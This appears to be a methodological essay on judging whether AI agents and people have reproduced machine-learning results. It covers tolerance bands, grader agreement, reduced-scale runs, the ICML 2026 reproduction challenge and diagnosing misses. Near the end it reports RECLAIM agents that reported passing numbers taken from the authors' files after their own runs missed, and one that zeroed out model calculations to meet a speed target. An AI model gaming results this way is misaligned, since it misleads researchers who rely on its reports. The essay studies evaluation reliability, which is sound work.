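A tolerance band around each point is a poor way to judge a curve. If a curve has 20 points that vary independently, and each band accepts 95% of faithful results, a faithful curve would pass at all 20 points only 36% of the time. Neighbouring points usually move together, so the real figure is higher, but it is hard to calculate. A simpler method is to judge a few features of the curve chosen in advance, such as its final level, its direction between two stated points or the place where it crosses another curve.

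An obvious test of a scaling trend is whether each larger model beats the next smaller one. Suppose a paper trains models of three sizes, each twice as large as the last, and accuracy truly rises by 1.0 point per doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. One faithful run per size gives the right order 63% of the time. If size had no effect, the same order would still appear by chance 17% of the time.

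Fitting a straight line works better. If the rule requires a slope of at least 0.5 points per doubling, a faithful reproduction passes 81% of the time and one with no trend passes 19% of the time. This gives far fewer false rejections and only slightly more false acceptances. But a straight line can miss a levelling-off or a dip in the middle, so if the paper's claim is about the shape of the trend, the rule has to test that shape.

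To compare two complete rankings, a grader can use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Five methods make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.8. A random ranking of five methods has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the published one exactly and a 4% chance of reaching at least 0.8. Allowing one swap is sensible when two methods are nearly tied, because faithful runs will often reverse them. The grader can also list the near-ties in advance and ignore their order.

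With many datasets, a team can count how often A wins. Under the same assumptions as in the table, with one run per method, a rule that requires eight wins out of ten accepts 71% of faithful reproductions and 5% of reproductions when there is no effect. A rule that requires an average lead of at least 0.5 points accepts 92% and 8%, respectively. Average ranks need more care because they depend on which methods are in the comparison. If a reproduction leaves out two of the methods that the paper compared with A, A's average rank can change even if its scores don't.

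For Result Match requirements, PaperBench's judge reads text files that are likely to contain tables. It does not look at plots, so an agent that saves a curve only as an image may get no credit for it.

### Images and other qualitative outputs

A paper on image generation may claim that its pictures are sharper or follow the prompt more closely. No two runs will produce the same pictures, so the grader has to judge a property of the whole set. One way is to fix the prompts in advance, generate images with both the new method and the baseline, and have people choose between the two images for each prompt without knowing which method made which. If the methods are equally good, the new one wins 15 or more of 20 independent comparisons only 2% of the time. But if people prefer the new method in 75% of comparisons on average, it wins 15 or more only 62% of the time, so a reliable test needs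 more than 20 comparisons.

A language model can replace the human viewers only to a limited extent. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. People compared pairs of results and expressed a clear preference in 2,990 of 4,270 judgements. An automated judge scored the same figure higher in 72% of those, and agreement was higher when its two scores were far apart. When ties counted as a third possible answer, agreement fell to 51–53%, depending on how large a score difference counted as a tie. Small differences in appearance are therefore a weak basis for a verdict.

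Claims stated in words raise a similar problem. In *RebuttalBench*, agents run the kind of new experiments that authors add when responding to reviewers, and a judge decides whether the resulting tables "fully support" the authors' claims. This verdict is most reliable when the authors state in the claim which numbers have to be higher and by how much.

### How far graders agree on "the same conclusion"

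Belz would keep conclusions out of the assessment. Belz adopts definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, in which reproducibility is a property of measurements, "not objects, scores, results or conclusions". Readers can disagree about whether a conclusion has been reproduced. The essay-grading program's score fell from 0.726 to 0.680 in reruns, and Belz notes that many language researchers would consider an improvement of that size impressive. One reader could say that the program still works and the conclusion stands, while another could point out that a rival with a score of 0.70 would now be ahead.

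When graders must decide for themselves what counts as agreement, their verdicts can differ widely. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole papers, in which language models judged whether its papers were comparable to human ones. The share they rated comparable ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on the model.

Liu and colleagues changed choices in published cancer analyses, such as which patients to include, and had a language model score how much each change affected the paper's conclusions. A medical expert on the team then reviewed ten cases that the model had scored as major. In seven, the expert thought the change only slightly qualified the conclusion. In two more, the alternative analysis was probably less defensible than the original, and one case remained unresolved.

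People often reply that graders agree much more if someone writes the conditions in advance. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, two language models graded the same work against 9,874 checklist items and agreed on 93%. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which evaluates research reports written by AI agents, found 85% agreement on 81,469 items.

These percentages overstate how reliably the graders agree, because two graders who pass most items will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is 0.71 for *RubricAtlas*, and the counts in *ARE-bench* give 0.72. Both values are well above chance, but the graders still disagree on some items, especially failures. In *ARE-bench*, the model Qwen passed 648 of the 1,764 items that DeepSeek failed, or 37%.

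Disagreements between the judges mostly affected the level of the scores, not the order of the agents. In *RubricAtlas*, the stricter judge scored reports 8 points lower on average, yet the two judges' rankings of ten agents put 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order (τ = 0.87). The second judge reversed none of the 28 pairs that the first had scored more than two points apart. Comparing agents is therefore safer than relying on absolute scores when the judge may change.

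Two language models can share a mistake, so neither result shows that the judges were right, and comparisons with people are more informative. In RECLAIM, human graders scored 396 runs using the same written rules as the automated grader, without knowing its scores. The automated grader's verdicts on which runs reproduced the paper matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. The evidence supports the reply, but it does not measure how much of the disagreement written conditions remove, because all these checklists also cover many things besides conclusions and none of the studies had the same graders judge the same work with and without written conditions.

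People who write conditions for a benchmark may choose different rules for the same claim, as the agent in Hans and Bilionis's study sometimes did from one run to the next. But they can settle which rule to use before anyone sees a result.

For LayerNorm Scaling, the condition "the technique improves the model" leaves the grader to decide almost everything. A better condition would be: "Train the model with and without the technique, using the same three seeds for each. The mean perplexity must be at least 0.5 lower with the technique." Two graders who accept the runs as faithful would then have little room to disagree, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's benefit of 0.14 would clearly fail.

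Before using such conditions on a large scale, a benchmark designer can test them on attempts known to be good or bad. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) does this for checklists in which every item has to pass, and reports the share of correct outputs that pass separately from the share of flawed outputs that fail. For a reproduction benchmark, subtracting these shares from 100% would give the rates of false rejection and false acceptance, respectively. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between these rates. If 90% of the test attempts were good, a grader that passed everything would be right 90% of the time but would accept every bad attempt.

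## Judging reproductions run at reduced scale

A tolerance band or a minimum gap is useful only if the team can afford to run the experiment. In July 2026 SAI, a company that checks papers with AI agents, tried to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a large machine learning conference. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reproducing a paper in full cost a median of about $8,900, and 17 papers cost over $100,000 each. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, adds that four of the papers depended on models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

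A team that cannot run the full experiment can try to reproduce it at a reduced scale, with a smaller model, less data, fewer steps or fewer seeds than the original. The team then has to work out which of the paper's claims the smaller run can test.

### What each cut changes

In the formula Y = μ + D + ε, some reductions in scale leave μ unchanged and only make the estimate of it noisier. If a reproduction runs two seeds instead of five, for example, the published value is still the right one to compare with. Using a smaller model, less training data or fewer steps changes μ, and the paper may never have measured the new value.

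| Cut | What the team can still test | What it can no longer test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer seeds | The published value, with a wider band | How much results vary, or a best-of-N score |
| Fewer datasets | The published value on each dataset it keeps | An average over all the datasets, or a claim to win on most of them |
| Fewer test examples | The published value, with extra sampling error | Small differences between methods |
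| Smaller search for hyperparameters | Everything, if the paper gives its final settings | Otherwise the final score, and any comparison in which one method gets more tuning |
| Fewer training steps | Claims about early training, such as faster initial progress | The final score and ranking, and anything that goes wrong late in training |
| Less training data | Claims about learning from little data | The final score, and rankings of methods that gain different amounts from more data |
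| Smaller model | Whether the technique helps at that size | The final score, and claims about what large models can do |

A team can calculate the effect of some of these cuts. If it tests a SharpZO model on a random 500 images instead of the whole test set, an accuracy near 79% will have a sampling standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If a paper reports the best of five runs and the team makes only two, the team's best run will average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of five.

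Cutting training steps takes more care. Many training programs lower the learning rate over the planned length of the run. If a team stops a 100,000-step run after 10,000 steps, the learning rate is still high, and the model usually performs worse than one trained on a schedule designed for 10,000 steps. The team should shorten the schedule as well as the run. Short runs can also be noisier. Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers would need about 14 times as many seeds after four passes through the data as after 64 to give the same precision.

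A smaller model may need a different learning rate. If a team keeps the paper's settings and the technique fails, the settings may be the cause. The team should retune both the technique and the baseline at the smaller size, with the same number of trials for each.

### Configurations from the paper and invented ones

Some papers report a smaller experiment alongside their main one. The smaller experiment has a published value, so a team can judge its reproduction against that value with an ordinary tolerance band. Salunkhe and colleagues could therefore target the suitable configuration in each paper that required the least compute.

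If the reproducer uses a smaller configuration that the paper doesn't report, there is no published value to match. Suppose a team halves the number of layers in the LayerNorm Scaling experiment and gets a perplexity of 30. The published 25.76 belongs to a different model, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the reproduction succeeded. The team also has to train the smaller model without the technique, and can then test only the relational claim that the technique helps at this size.

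Scaling down an experiment can remove the thing the claim is about. One logbook in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* concerns a method that, among other benefits, should lower the peak memory a model needs to process its prompt. The reproduction tested an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten mathematics problems, with two attempts at each. The model solved three of the ten, and its wrong answers were longer than its right ones (317 words on average, against 228). This result is described in the logbook as "directionally consistent with the paper's claim at toy scale". But the experiment did not use the method or measure memory, so no result could have counted against the claim. Before a small run, the team should write down a result that would count against the claim.

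### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

Hugging Face, which hosts machine learning models and data, and alphaXiv, which builds tools for reproducing papers, organised a public attempt to check every ICML 2026 paper. It ran from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants picked a paper, had a coding agent work on it and published a logbook of the experiments. The language model GLM-5.2 then judged each claim.

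The rules from Hugging Face (2026) award two points for either a full reproduction or a full falsification, so the scoring did not favor agreeing with a paper. A "toy" reproduction, which earns one point, is one with reduced scale or scope, such as a subset of the data, a proxy task or a model far below the original's class. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's instructions for agents, allows a toy run only if the real experiment is unavailable or infeasible, and requires the agent to explain why.

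No breakdown of verdicts for the whole challenge is available here, but a commenter recounted those of the top two participants under a post by ProCreations, who placed second:

| Verdict | Points | ai-sherpa (first place) | ProCreations (second place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 2 | 1,770 | 1,614 |
| Falsified | 2 | 160 | 267 |
| Toy | 1 | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Logbooks | | 363 | 352 |

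*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the organisers' account by Abid, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested, and independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Many of the inconclusive cases came from missing materials or tests of limited scale.

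The total of 35,908 probably counts a claim again each time another team tested it. The total averages 16 claims per paper but only 5.3 per logbook, and the top two participants also averaged 5.3 and 5.5 per logbook. This matters for the 23%, because a paper with more verdicts has more chances to receive a wrong one. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of claims as falsified, independently each time, 15% of papers with 16 verdicts would have at least one such error. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers re-verified every claimed falsification, and Abid notes that some did not hold up. However, several authors confirmed problems in their papers and began corrections.

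The leaders in the table received surprisingly few toy verdicts, given the budgets. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked. That buys ten hours on an H100 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume. At SAI's median cost per paper, reproducing ai-sherpa's 363 papers would have cost $3.2 million. The most likely explanation is that the leaders chose papers whose claims cost little to check, such as theorems that a program can check numerically, but the judge may also have counted some smaller runs as full scale.

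On a literal reading of the rules, a small run that agrees with the paper earns a point and one that disagrees earns nothing. A failed small run shouldn't count as a falsification, but this scoring gives participants a reason to publish only the small runs that succeed.

A reproduction can use a different language model without becoming a toy run, provided the new model is of a similar class, the paper's contribution is not the model itself and the logbook documents the change. Swapping models makes many papers affordable to reproduce, but it can change the result. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, another 34% had weakened and one had reversed. A swap between similar models should affect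 results less, since much of the change in that study came from newer models being more capable. Still, if the finding is about how models behave, swapping the model tests whether the finding generalises, and a failure to reproduce it does not show that the original result was wrong.

### Effects that a small test misses

Abid describes several problems, including counterexamples that appear late and that short experiments had missed. Suppose a paper claims that an algorithm never becomes unstable, and a team sees no instability in 1,000 steps. If the chance of instability is the same at every step, the team can be 95% confident that it is below about 0.3% per step. That still allows as many as about 300 failures over 100,000 steps. If instability can begin only after step 5,000, the short run provides no evidence about it.

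A reproduction can also test too narrow a range of settings. The commenter who recounted the leaderboard found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified for one team and falsified for another. One is a corollary in *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, a paper whose claims a team can check without a GPU, as Tang did. The corollary covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the balanced point was a local maximum, which contradicts the corollary. Another participant, AceVikings, tested α at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, at three widths, and found what the paper predicts. At α = 0.66, AceVikings got a mismatch but attributed it to slow convergence.

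Each verdict fits the evidence in its own logbook. Together, the results support the corollary at the four lower values but contradict it at the endpoint, so the corollary as stated is false. The mismatch at 0.66 deserved a longer run, because it would eventually disappear if it came from slow convergence but persist if the failure were real.

Scale can also reverse a ranking. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) compared transformers with ResNets, an older design for classifying images. The transformers did worse than ResNets of similar size when both were pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when both were pretrained on about 300 million. A team that could run only the ImageNet experiment might make no mistakes and still conclude that ResNets were better.

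### Arguing from small to large

A single small experiment cannot reveal a reversal like this, but several sizes in a row may show one coming. Suppose a paper claims that method A beats method B with a model of 1.6 billion parameters. A team can afford four smaller sizes, and finds these gains for A (invented figures):

| Parameters | Gain of A over B |
|---|---|
| 25 million | 2.0 points |
| 50 million | 1.7 points |
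| 100 million | 1.3 points |
| 200 million | 1.0 point |

A wins all four comparisons, so each would count as a success if we checked only the ordering. But a straight line fitted to the gains falls by 0.34 points with each doubling of model size. The paper's model is three doublings larger than the largest one tested here, and the line predicts a gain of −0.03 points at that size.

This prediction needs an error estimate. If each measured gain has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the line at size x₀ is

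σ · √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where n is the number of sizes, x counts doublings and x̄ is the average of the sizes tested. The second term grows as x₀ moves away from the sizes in the experiment. If σ is 0.3 points, the standard error is 0.15 in the middle of the four sizes but 0.62 at 1.6 billion parameters. The 95% interval for the gain there is −1.25 to 1.19 points, so the small runs do not settle which method is better. Adding one more size, at 800 million parameters, would cut the half-width from 1.22 to 0.64. A run close to the full size is worth much more here than another tiny one.

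The interval also assumes that the line stays straight at larger sizes, which a good fit at small sizes cannot guarantee. The team can test this assumption by predicting the result of its next experiment before running it. For 400 million parameters, extrapolating the line gives a predicted measured gain of 0.65 points, with a 95% interval of −0.28 to 1.58. This interval is so wide that the test is easy to pass. With four times as many seeds at every size, the interval shrinks to 0.19 to 1.11, and a measured gain of 1.5 would show that the trend is unreliable. Stating the prediction first also prevents the team from choosing a curve afterwards to fit the result.

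*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, Faraday, that took some of these precautions when reproducing a figure from GNoME, a project on discovering new materials. The figure shows that models predict atomic forces better after training on more data. Faraday trained five times at each data size and reported the spread. The best attempt by a rival agent, Codex, used one seed per size and gave no uncertainty, so a reader could not tell a trend from chance. Falck and colleagues picked this example from the tasks where Faraday had its largest lead, so it is not typical of either agent.

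### One full-size run or many small ones

Suppose a team has 96 H100-hours, which is exactly enough to train one full-size language model. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data, so halving both cuts the cost to a quarter. The paper claims that a technique raises accuracy by 1.0 point, and results have a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds at every size. The team could spend its budget in three ways:

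| Plan | Runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1, with the technique | Whether the model reaches the published score |
| Quarter size, quarter data | 8 with the technique, 8 without | Whether the technique helps at that size |
| Four sizes, from a sixteenth to a half | 10 with, 10 without | Whether the gain grows or shrinks with size |

Only the single full-size run can test the published score, but it is a poor test of the technique. If the published score also comes from one run, the tolerance band has to be ±2.2 points, so a model that gains nothing from the technique would usually pass. The team also has no baseline of its own to compare that run with.

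At quarter size, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A rule that requires a difference of at least 0.5 points accepts 89% of faithful reproductions if the true gain is still 1.0 point, and 11% if the technique does nothing. Passing this rule is strong evidence that the technique helps the quarter-size model, but it provides no evidence about the published score.

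For the plan with four sizes, the team could run each method three times at each of a sixteenth, an eighth and a quarter of full size, and once at half size. This takes 95.25 hours. If the trend is straight, a line fitted to the four gains, with less weight on the noisier half-size result, predicts the full-size gain with a standard error of 1.08 points. A direct comparison, with one full-size run of each method, would take twice as many hours and have a similar standard deviation of 1.13 points. Neither is precise enough to confirm a gain of 1.0 point.

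The right scale for a reproduction depends on the claim. Someone who wants to use a released model of a particular size needs a full-size run. If the paper presents a general technique, a quarter-size comparison is usually the best use of the money. Running the comparison at four sizes makes sense when the claim is about scaling, or when there is a specific reason to suspect that the gain will vanish in larger models.

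### How benchmarks treat limited compute

A benchmark can scale experiments down to fit limited compute or provide enough compute to run them in full. Falck and colleagues take the first approach in Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, an agent must reproduce one figure without seeing it, within 60 minutes on one-seventh of an H200 chip. If the original experiment needs more than that, the agent is prompted to produce the most faithful scaled-down version.

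Replica counts a good reduced-scale run as a success by definition. A language model writes the grading criteria for each task without seeing the original figure, so that they do not depend too much on exact values. A second model, which sees the figure, averages five scores: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the results support the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its compute, and whether it acted honestly. The average measures how well the agent carried out a small version of the study, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that it reproduced 80% of the paper.

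People find it hard to agree on what makes a good small-scale version of an experiment. On tasks chosen because two automated judges disagreed about them, pairs of human experts ranked the attempts with an average Kendall's τ of only 0.30, and the main judge agreed with the experts at 0.19. Falck and colleagues asked researchers behind four of the original papers for comments, and one objection was that "the problem selected is probably too easy". An easy problem can hide a real difference between two methods because both may score nearly 100%.

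All the agents scored lower on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest two reasons: language models have seen less text about these papers, and the papers' experiments use more compute, which makes them harder to scale down. In a further test on eight figures, they gave agents up to eight hours on eight B300 chips, which is closer to what the original experiments used. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 on five of the eight figures. If the two were equally good, Faraday would still win on five or more figures over a third of the time by chance. Even a clear win would have shown only that the agent's skills transfer to larger experiments, without showing that its small-scale findings hold there.

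RECLAIM instead sets a budget for each paper, averaging 25.5 H100-hours. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated most of these budgets because only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough information to determine the budget directly. Agents still did worse on papers that needed more compute. In the group with the largest budgets, they reproduced one target in 48 attempts and used only 6.2% of the time available. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that experiments needing more compute are also more complicated, because more of them require a full training run.

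A uniform time limit can have a bigger effect. NatureBench gives agents four hours for every task, and Salunkhe and colleagues note that its developers attribute 24.4% of failed runs to a lack of time or budget. Those failures are weak evidence of whether the agents could have done the work with more time. Anyone who sets such a limit should report attempts that ran out of time separately from those that finished and missed the target.

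### What a failed small run shows

A small run can refute a claim that covers its own scale. For example, if a technique fails to help a small model in a careful run, that is enough to refute the claim that it helps models of every size. The same result doesn't settle a claim made only about large models.

A failed reproduction at reduced scale can still be informative if the team states how large an effect it has ruled out. Suppose 16 quarter-size runs show an average gain of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval of −0.7 to 0.9. The technique probably does not deliver the originally claimed 1.0-point gain at that size. The original claim can still be true if the gain grows with scale, which a half-size experiment could test. With only one run of each method, the interval would be −2.1 to 2.3 points, and the team would have learned almost nothing.

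Before reporting that a result failed to reproduce at reduced scale, the team should check that the small experiment could have detected the effect. For example, it can use the same setup to test a standard technique that reliably helps small models. If that technique shows no benefit either, the task is probably too easy, the training too short or the code faulty.

The verdict should give the scale as a number, because a label such as "toy" covers both a half-size model on the full data and ten mathematics problems on an unrelated one. Hugging Face's instructions for the ICML challenge require a table that sets the reproduction beside a full replication. For the quarter-size plan, with an invented gain of 0.9 points and H100 time at $2 an hour, it could look like this:

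| | This reproduction | Full replication |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A quarter of the parameters and data; 8 runs with the technique, 8 without | All parameters and data; 8 runs with, 8 without |
| Hardware | One H100 | One H100 |
| Compute time | 96 hours | 1,536 hours |
| Cost | $192 | $3,072 |
| Outcome | Gain of 0.9 points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.7) | Not run |

The verdict would then read: "The technique improves accuracy at a quarter of the published model size and data. We did not test the published score or the gain at full size."

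## Deciding what a missed target means

A result can fall outside the tolerance band for four main reasons. The reproducer may have made a mistake, the run may have been unusual by chance, a different machine or software library may have shifted the result, or faithful runs may not give the published figure. Occasionally the grading is wrong, as it was for the eight CORE-Bench tasks that the maintainers regraded. Someone scoring an AI agent should count only the agent's own mistakes against it, while someone checking a paper mainly wants to know whether the published figure can be reproduced.

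Suppose a team has no reference runs of SharpZO and accepts any result within 2.77 points of the published 79.42%. The team gets 75.9% (an invented figure), 0.75 points below the accepted range. For each explanation, the table shows what further runs should give if that explanation alone is true.

| Explanation | Average over new seeds | Authors' code on the same machine | Faithful runs by other people |
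|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the rerun | Misses | Matches | Match |
| Chance | Matches | Matches | Match |
| Machine or library | Misses | Misses | Match on other machines |
| Published figure | Misses | Misses | Miss |

In practice, a missed target can be hard to interpret. If the public code has a fault that the authors' own copy lacked, as with LayerNorm Scaling, a reproduction can miss the target on every machine even though the paper is right.

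### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest check is to confirm the configuration: the version of the data, the split, the settings the program actually used, the metric and the statistic. The data should come first. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending up to 40 hours on each. For five papers, the dataset the team found online did not match the paper's description, and four papers did not explain how the data were divided for training and testing. The team at least partly reproduced half of the 22 papers, but none of those with these data problems. It at least partly reproduced all four papers whose code did not specify random seeds. The team compared 20 kinds of problem across only 22 papers, so some of this pattern could be luck.

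Sometimes the size of the miss suggests a problem with the data. Wang and colleagues describe a paper on pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a neural network. The paper's released code assigned all 10,000 validation images to one class. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the code, it got a loss of 8.898, while the paper reports 2.303. A model that gave all 200 classes equal probability would have a loss of ln 200, or 5.30. A trained model that does much worse than that is probably being evaluated against the wrong labels. With the correct labels, the loss was 2.288.

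A large miss can also come from computing the wrong statistic. The published score for SCIQL, a method that trains a program to act in a particular style, was 58.6, averaged over six criteria and five seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 19.70 because it used one criterion, one seed and the wrong column of the output. A later attempt with the right procedure gave 55.66.

The next check is to match an intermediate quantity the paper reports, such as the number of parameters or the score of a baseline. In an example from Salunkhe and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 had to write a method from scratch and reach a target of 65.9%. Its version of the baseline reached 54.21%, compared with 61.4% in the original paper. This suggested a fault in something the baseline and the new method shared, such as the data or the training loop. The agent built on this baseline anyway, and its best result was 40.82%. Checking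 the baseline first would have saved the rest of the computing time.

If the configuration and the intermediate quantities look right, the team can repeat the experiment with new seeds. Five more SharpZO runs would take about 20 minutes on an H100. Their average should be much closer to 79.42% if the 75.9% was bad luck, and should stay near 75.9% if a bug caused it. The team should leave the original run out of this average, since its unusually low result is the only reason for repeating the experiment.

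Salunkhe and colleagues describe a miss that more runs could have helped to explain. Their agent, MiniMax-M2.7, got 39% for SemCoT on a set of mathematics questions where the SemCoT paper reports about 46%. The agent ran one seed on the 200 questions in the authors' file, although the paper describes 300. If the published figure also came from a single run, the difference between the two results could have a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points, in which case a gap of 7 points or more would occur by chance 12% of the time. The agent considered another run on the full test set, which it expected to take 2.1 H100-hours, but it stopped with 31 hours left and reported the 39%.

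A team that wrote its own program can also run the original code on the same machine. If the original code reproduces the paper's result, the machine did not cause the missed target, and the team can compare the two programs step by step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on a small scale while training a language model with the Default MoE method. It had replaced one of the original routines with a standard one, and the loss became undefined. A test on a small input showed that one of the inputs had the opposite meaning in the standard routine. After the fix, the loss at training steps 10 and 15 matched the loss with the original routine.

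If the authors' code also misses the target, the team should try another machine or software environment. For the essay-grading program, changing the environment closed most of the gap.

The most expensive check is to have other people make reference runs, ideally on separate machines and without seeing each other's work. Five runs of each of RECLAIM's 100 targets would take about 5,800 H100-hours, or $11,500 at $2 an hour, based on Salunkhe and colleagues' estimates of computing time. The team did not attempt human reproductions because of the work involved and because it would be hard to confirm with every paper's authors how the experiment was meant to run.

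### How often the cause remains unknown

Salunkhe and colleagues could not attribute 76 of the RECLAIM misses to either the agent or run-to-run variation. The two strongest agents account for 53 of these and the two weakest for 23, probably because an agent has to get the right experiment working before it can miss in this way. These misses were most common in the Retrain tier (37 in 132 attempts), followed by the Run tier (24 in 136) and the Reimplement tier (15 in 132). Training a model adds run-to-run variation, so chance may explain part of the difference, but training also gives an agent more opportunities to make mistakes.

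The number of chance misses is hard to estimate because RECLAIM's default tolerance does not depend on the spread of results. The label is also uncertain because a language model assigned it after reading each transcript.

Human reference runs narrow the possible explanations for a missed target but do not always identify the right one. The human reproducers working for Wang and colleagues were able to test 1,212 published figures, and 183 (15%) fell outside the interval around the human results. The five reproducers checked each other's set-ups against the paper, so one person's mistake is an unlikely explanation.

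Chance probably explains some of the 183 misses. A 95% prediction interval excludes one faithful figure in 20, which would be about 61 of the 1,212. The number could be lower because some intervals have a minimum width. At least 120 or so misses therefore need another explanation, though this estimate is rough because figures from the same paper often miss together. The papers may contain errors or selected results, or a fault in the released code may have affected all five people's results. Wang and colleagues do not break the 183 down by cause.

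The agents' misses in the same study are easier to interpret, because people had already reproduced every target the agents received. In the first round, which used the original code, 643 of 4,116 attempts either missed the target or produced no number. When the agents received repaired code and instructions, they succeeded on 558 of those 643 (87%). Most of these failures therefore came from problems that better materials could fix. However, 84 of the 3,143 earlier successes (2.7%) became numerical misses with the repaired materials. Chance probably caused some of these, but Wang and colleagues also found hardware effects and departures from the specified procedure.

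### When the published figure is the best of several runs

A published figure can be too high even if every run behind it was done correctly. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean, so a faithful reproduction will usually fall short of it.

Suppose SharpZO's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point, and its paper mentions five seeds without saying how it combined their results. A second team assumes that the reported accuracy is a mean and sets its tolerance band accordingly. The table shows how often the team would reject a faithful result.

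| What the team compares | Published figure is the mean of five | Published figure is the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| One run, within 2.15 points of the published figure | 5% | 20% |
| Mean of five runs, within 1.24 points of the published figure | 5% | 45% |
| One run, within a 95% prediction interval from five reference runs | 5% | 5% |

Averaging five runs makes the problem worse when the band is centred on the published figure. The average is a better estimate of the true mean and the band is narrower, but the band's centre is still 1.16 points too high on average. The prediction interval avoids this because it is centred on the mean of the reference runs.

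Reference runs protect the second team from a selected figure, but they rarely reveal that it was selected. Even if the team knew the true mean and standard deviation, a best-of-five figure would fall outside the 95% band only 12% of the time. The team can detect selection better by counting how many reproductions fall short across many figures. A new faithful run has a five in six chance of falling below the best of five, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. Over 12 independent figures, about ten reproductions should fall short if each reported figure was the best of five. If the figures came from single runs, about six should fall short, and ten or more would do so only 2% of the time.

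Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2021 review of language-processing research, which found that repeat experiments under the same conditions fell short of the original results more often than they exceeded them. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would reproducers' mistakes, since bugs usually lower scores.

Reporting the best of several runs is acceptable if the paper says so. The second team should then make the same number of runs and take its best, as Wang and colleagues required of their reproducers. With five runs on each side, the SharpZO band would be about ±1.85 points.

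### Repeating a run without biasing the verdict

Rerunning after a miss until a result matches gives a faulty program extra chances to pass by luck. The table compares this rule with others for a faulty program that passes one run in five, assuming that the team knows the true mean and standard deviation and that a faithful run passes 95% of the time.

| Rule | Faithful program passes | Faulty program passes |
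|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 20% |
| Up to five runs, stopping at the first match | over 99.9% | 67% |
| Five runs, of which at least three must match | 99.9% | 6% |
| Average of five runs, with a band narrowed to suit | 95% | under 0.1% |
| One run; after a miss, the average of five new runs decides | 99.8% | 20% |

Averaging five runs is the best choice when the team has enough compute. The rule in the last row takes less compute, because a faithful program usually needs only one run. The rule almost never rejects a faithful program, and a faulty program is not much more likely to pass than it was with one run.

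The team has to choose the rule, the number of runs and the seeds before it sees a result. It should also decide what makes a run invalid. It can replace a run if the log shows a crash or a wrong setting, but not because the score was disappointing. Wang and colleagues required their human reproducers to record corrected reruns separately, with the reason for each. When a simulation got stuck and left three averages undefined, one of their AI agents declined to repeat only that simulation, because that would have meant choosing runs by their outcome.

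Teams can also introduce bias by looking for bugs only after a miss. They then overlook mistakes that move the result towards the published value, so they should run the same configuration check after a match as after a miss.

A match also needs evidence that the reported run produced the number. In nine RECLAIM attempts, the main fault was that the agent measured a result that missed the target, then reported a passing number it had found in the authors' files. In another attempt, MiniMax-M2.7 was testing a way to make a language model generate text faster. When its faithful version missed the target speed, the agent replaced some of the model's calculations with zeros. Salunkhe and colleagues' grader scored the attempt 0.

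### The case for "undetermined"

A success rule with only two verdicts forces a guess when the available checks cannot identify the cause of a miss. It is better to allow three:

- "Reproduced" means that the result meets the conditions fixed in advance and the records show how the run produced it.
- "Not reproduced" means that repeated faithful runs miss, and that the authors' code or a second team's runs on another machine miss as well.
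- "Undetermined" means that the team has made the checks it could afford and more than one explanation is still plausible.

If the team finds a mistake in its own rerun, it should correct the mistake and start again. If it can't correct the mistake, the verdict on the paper is undetermined, though an agent's attempt still counts as a failure. The verdict is also undetermined when two teams reach opposite conclusions, until someone has compared what they ran.

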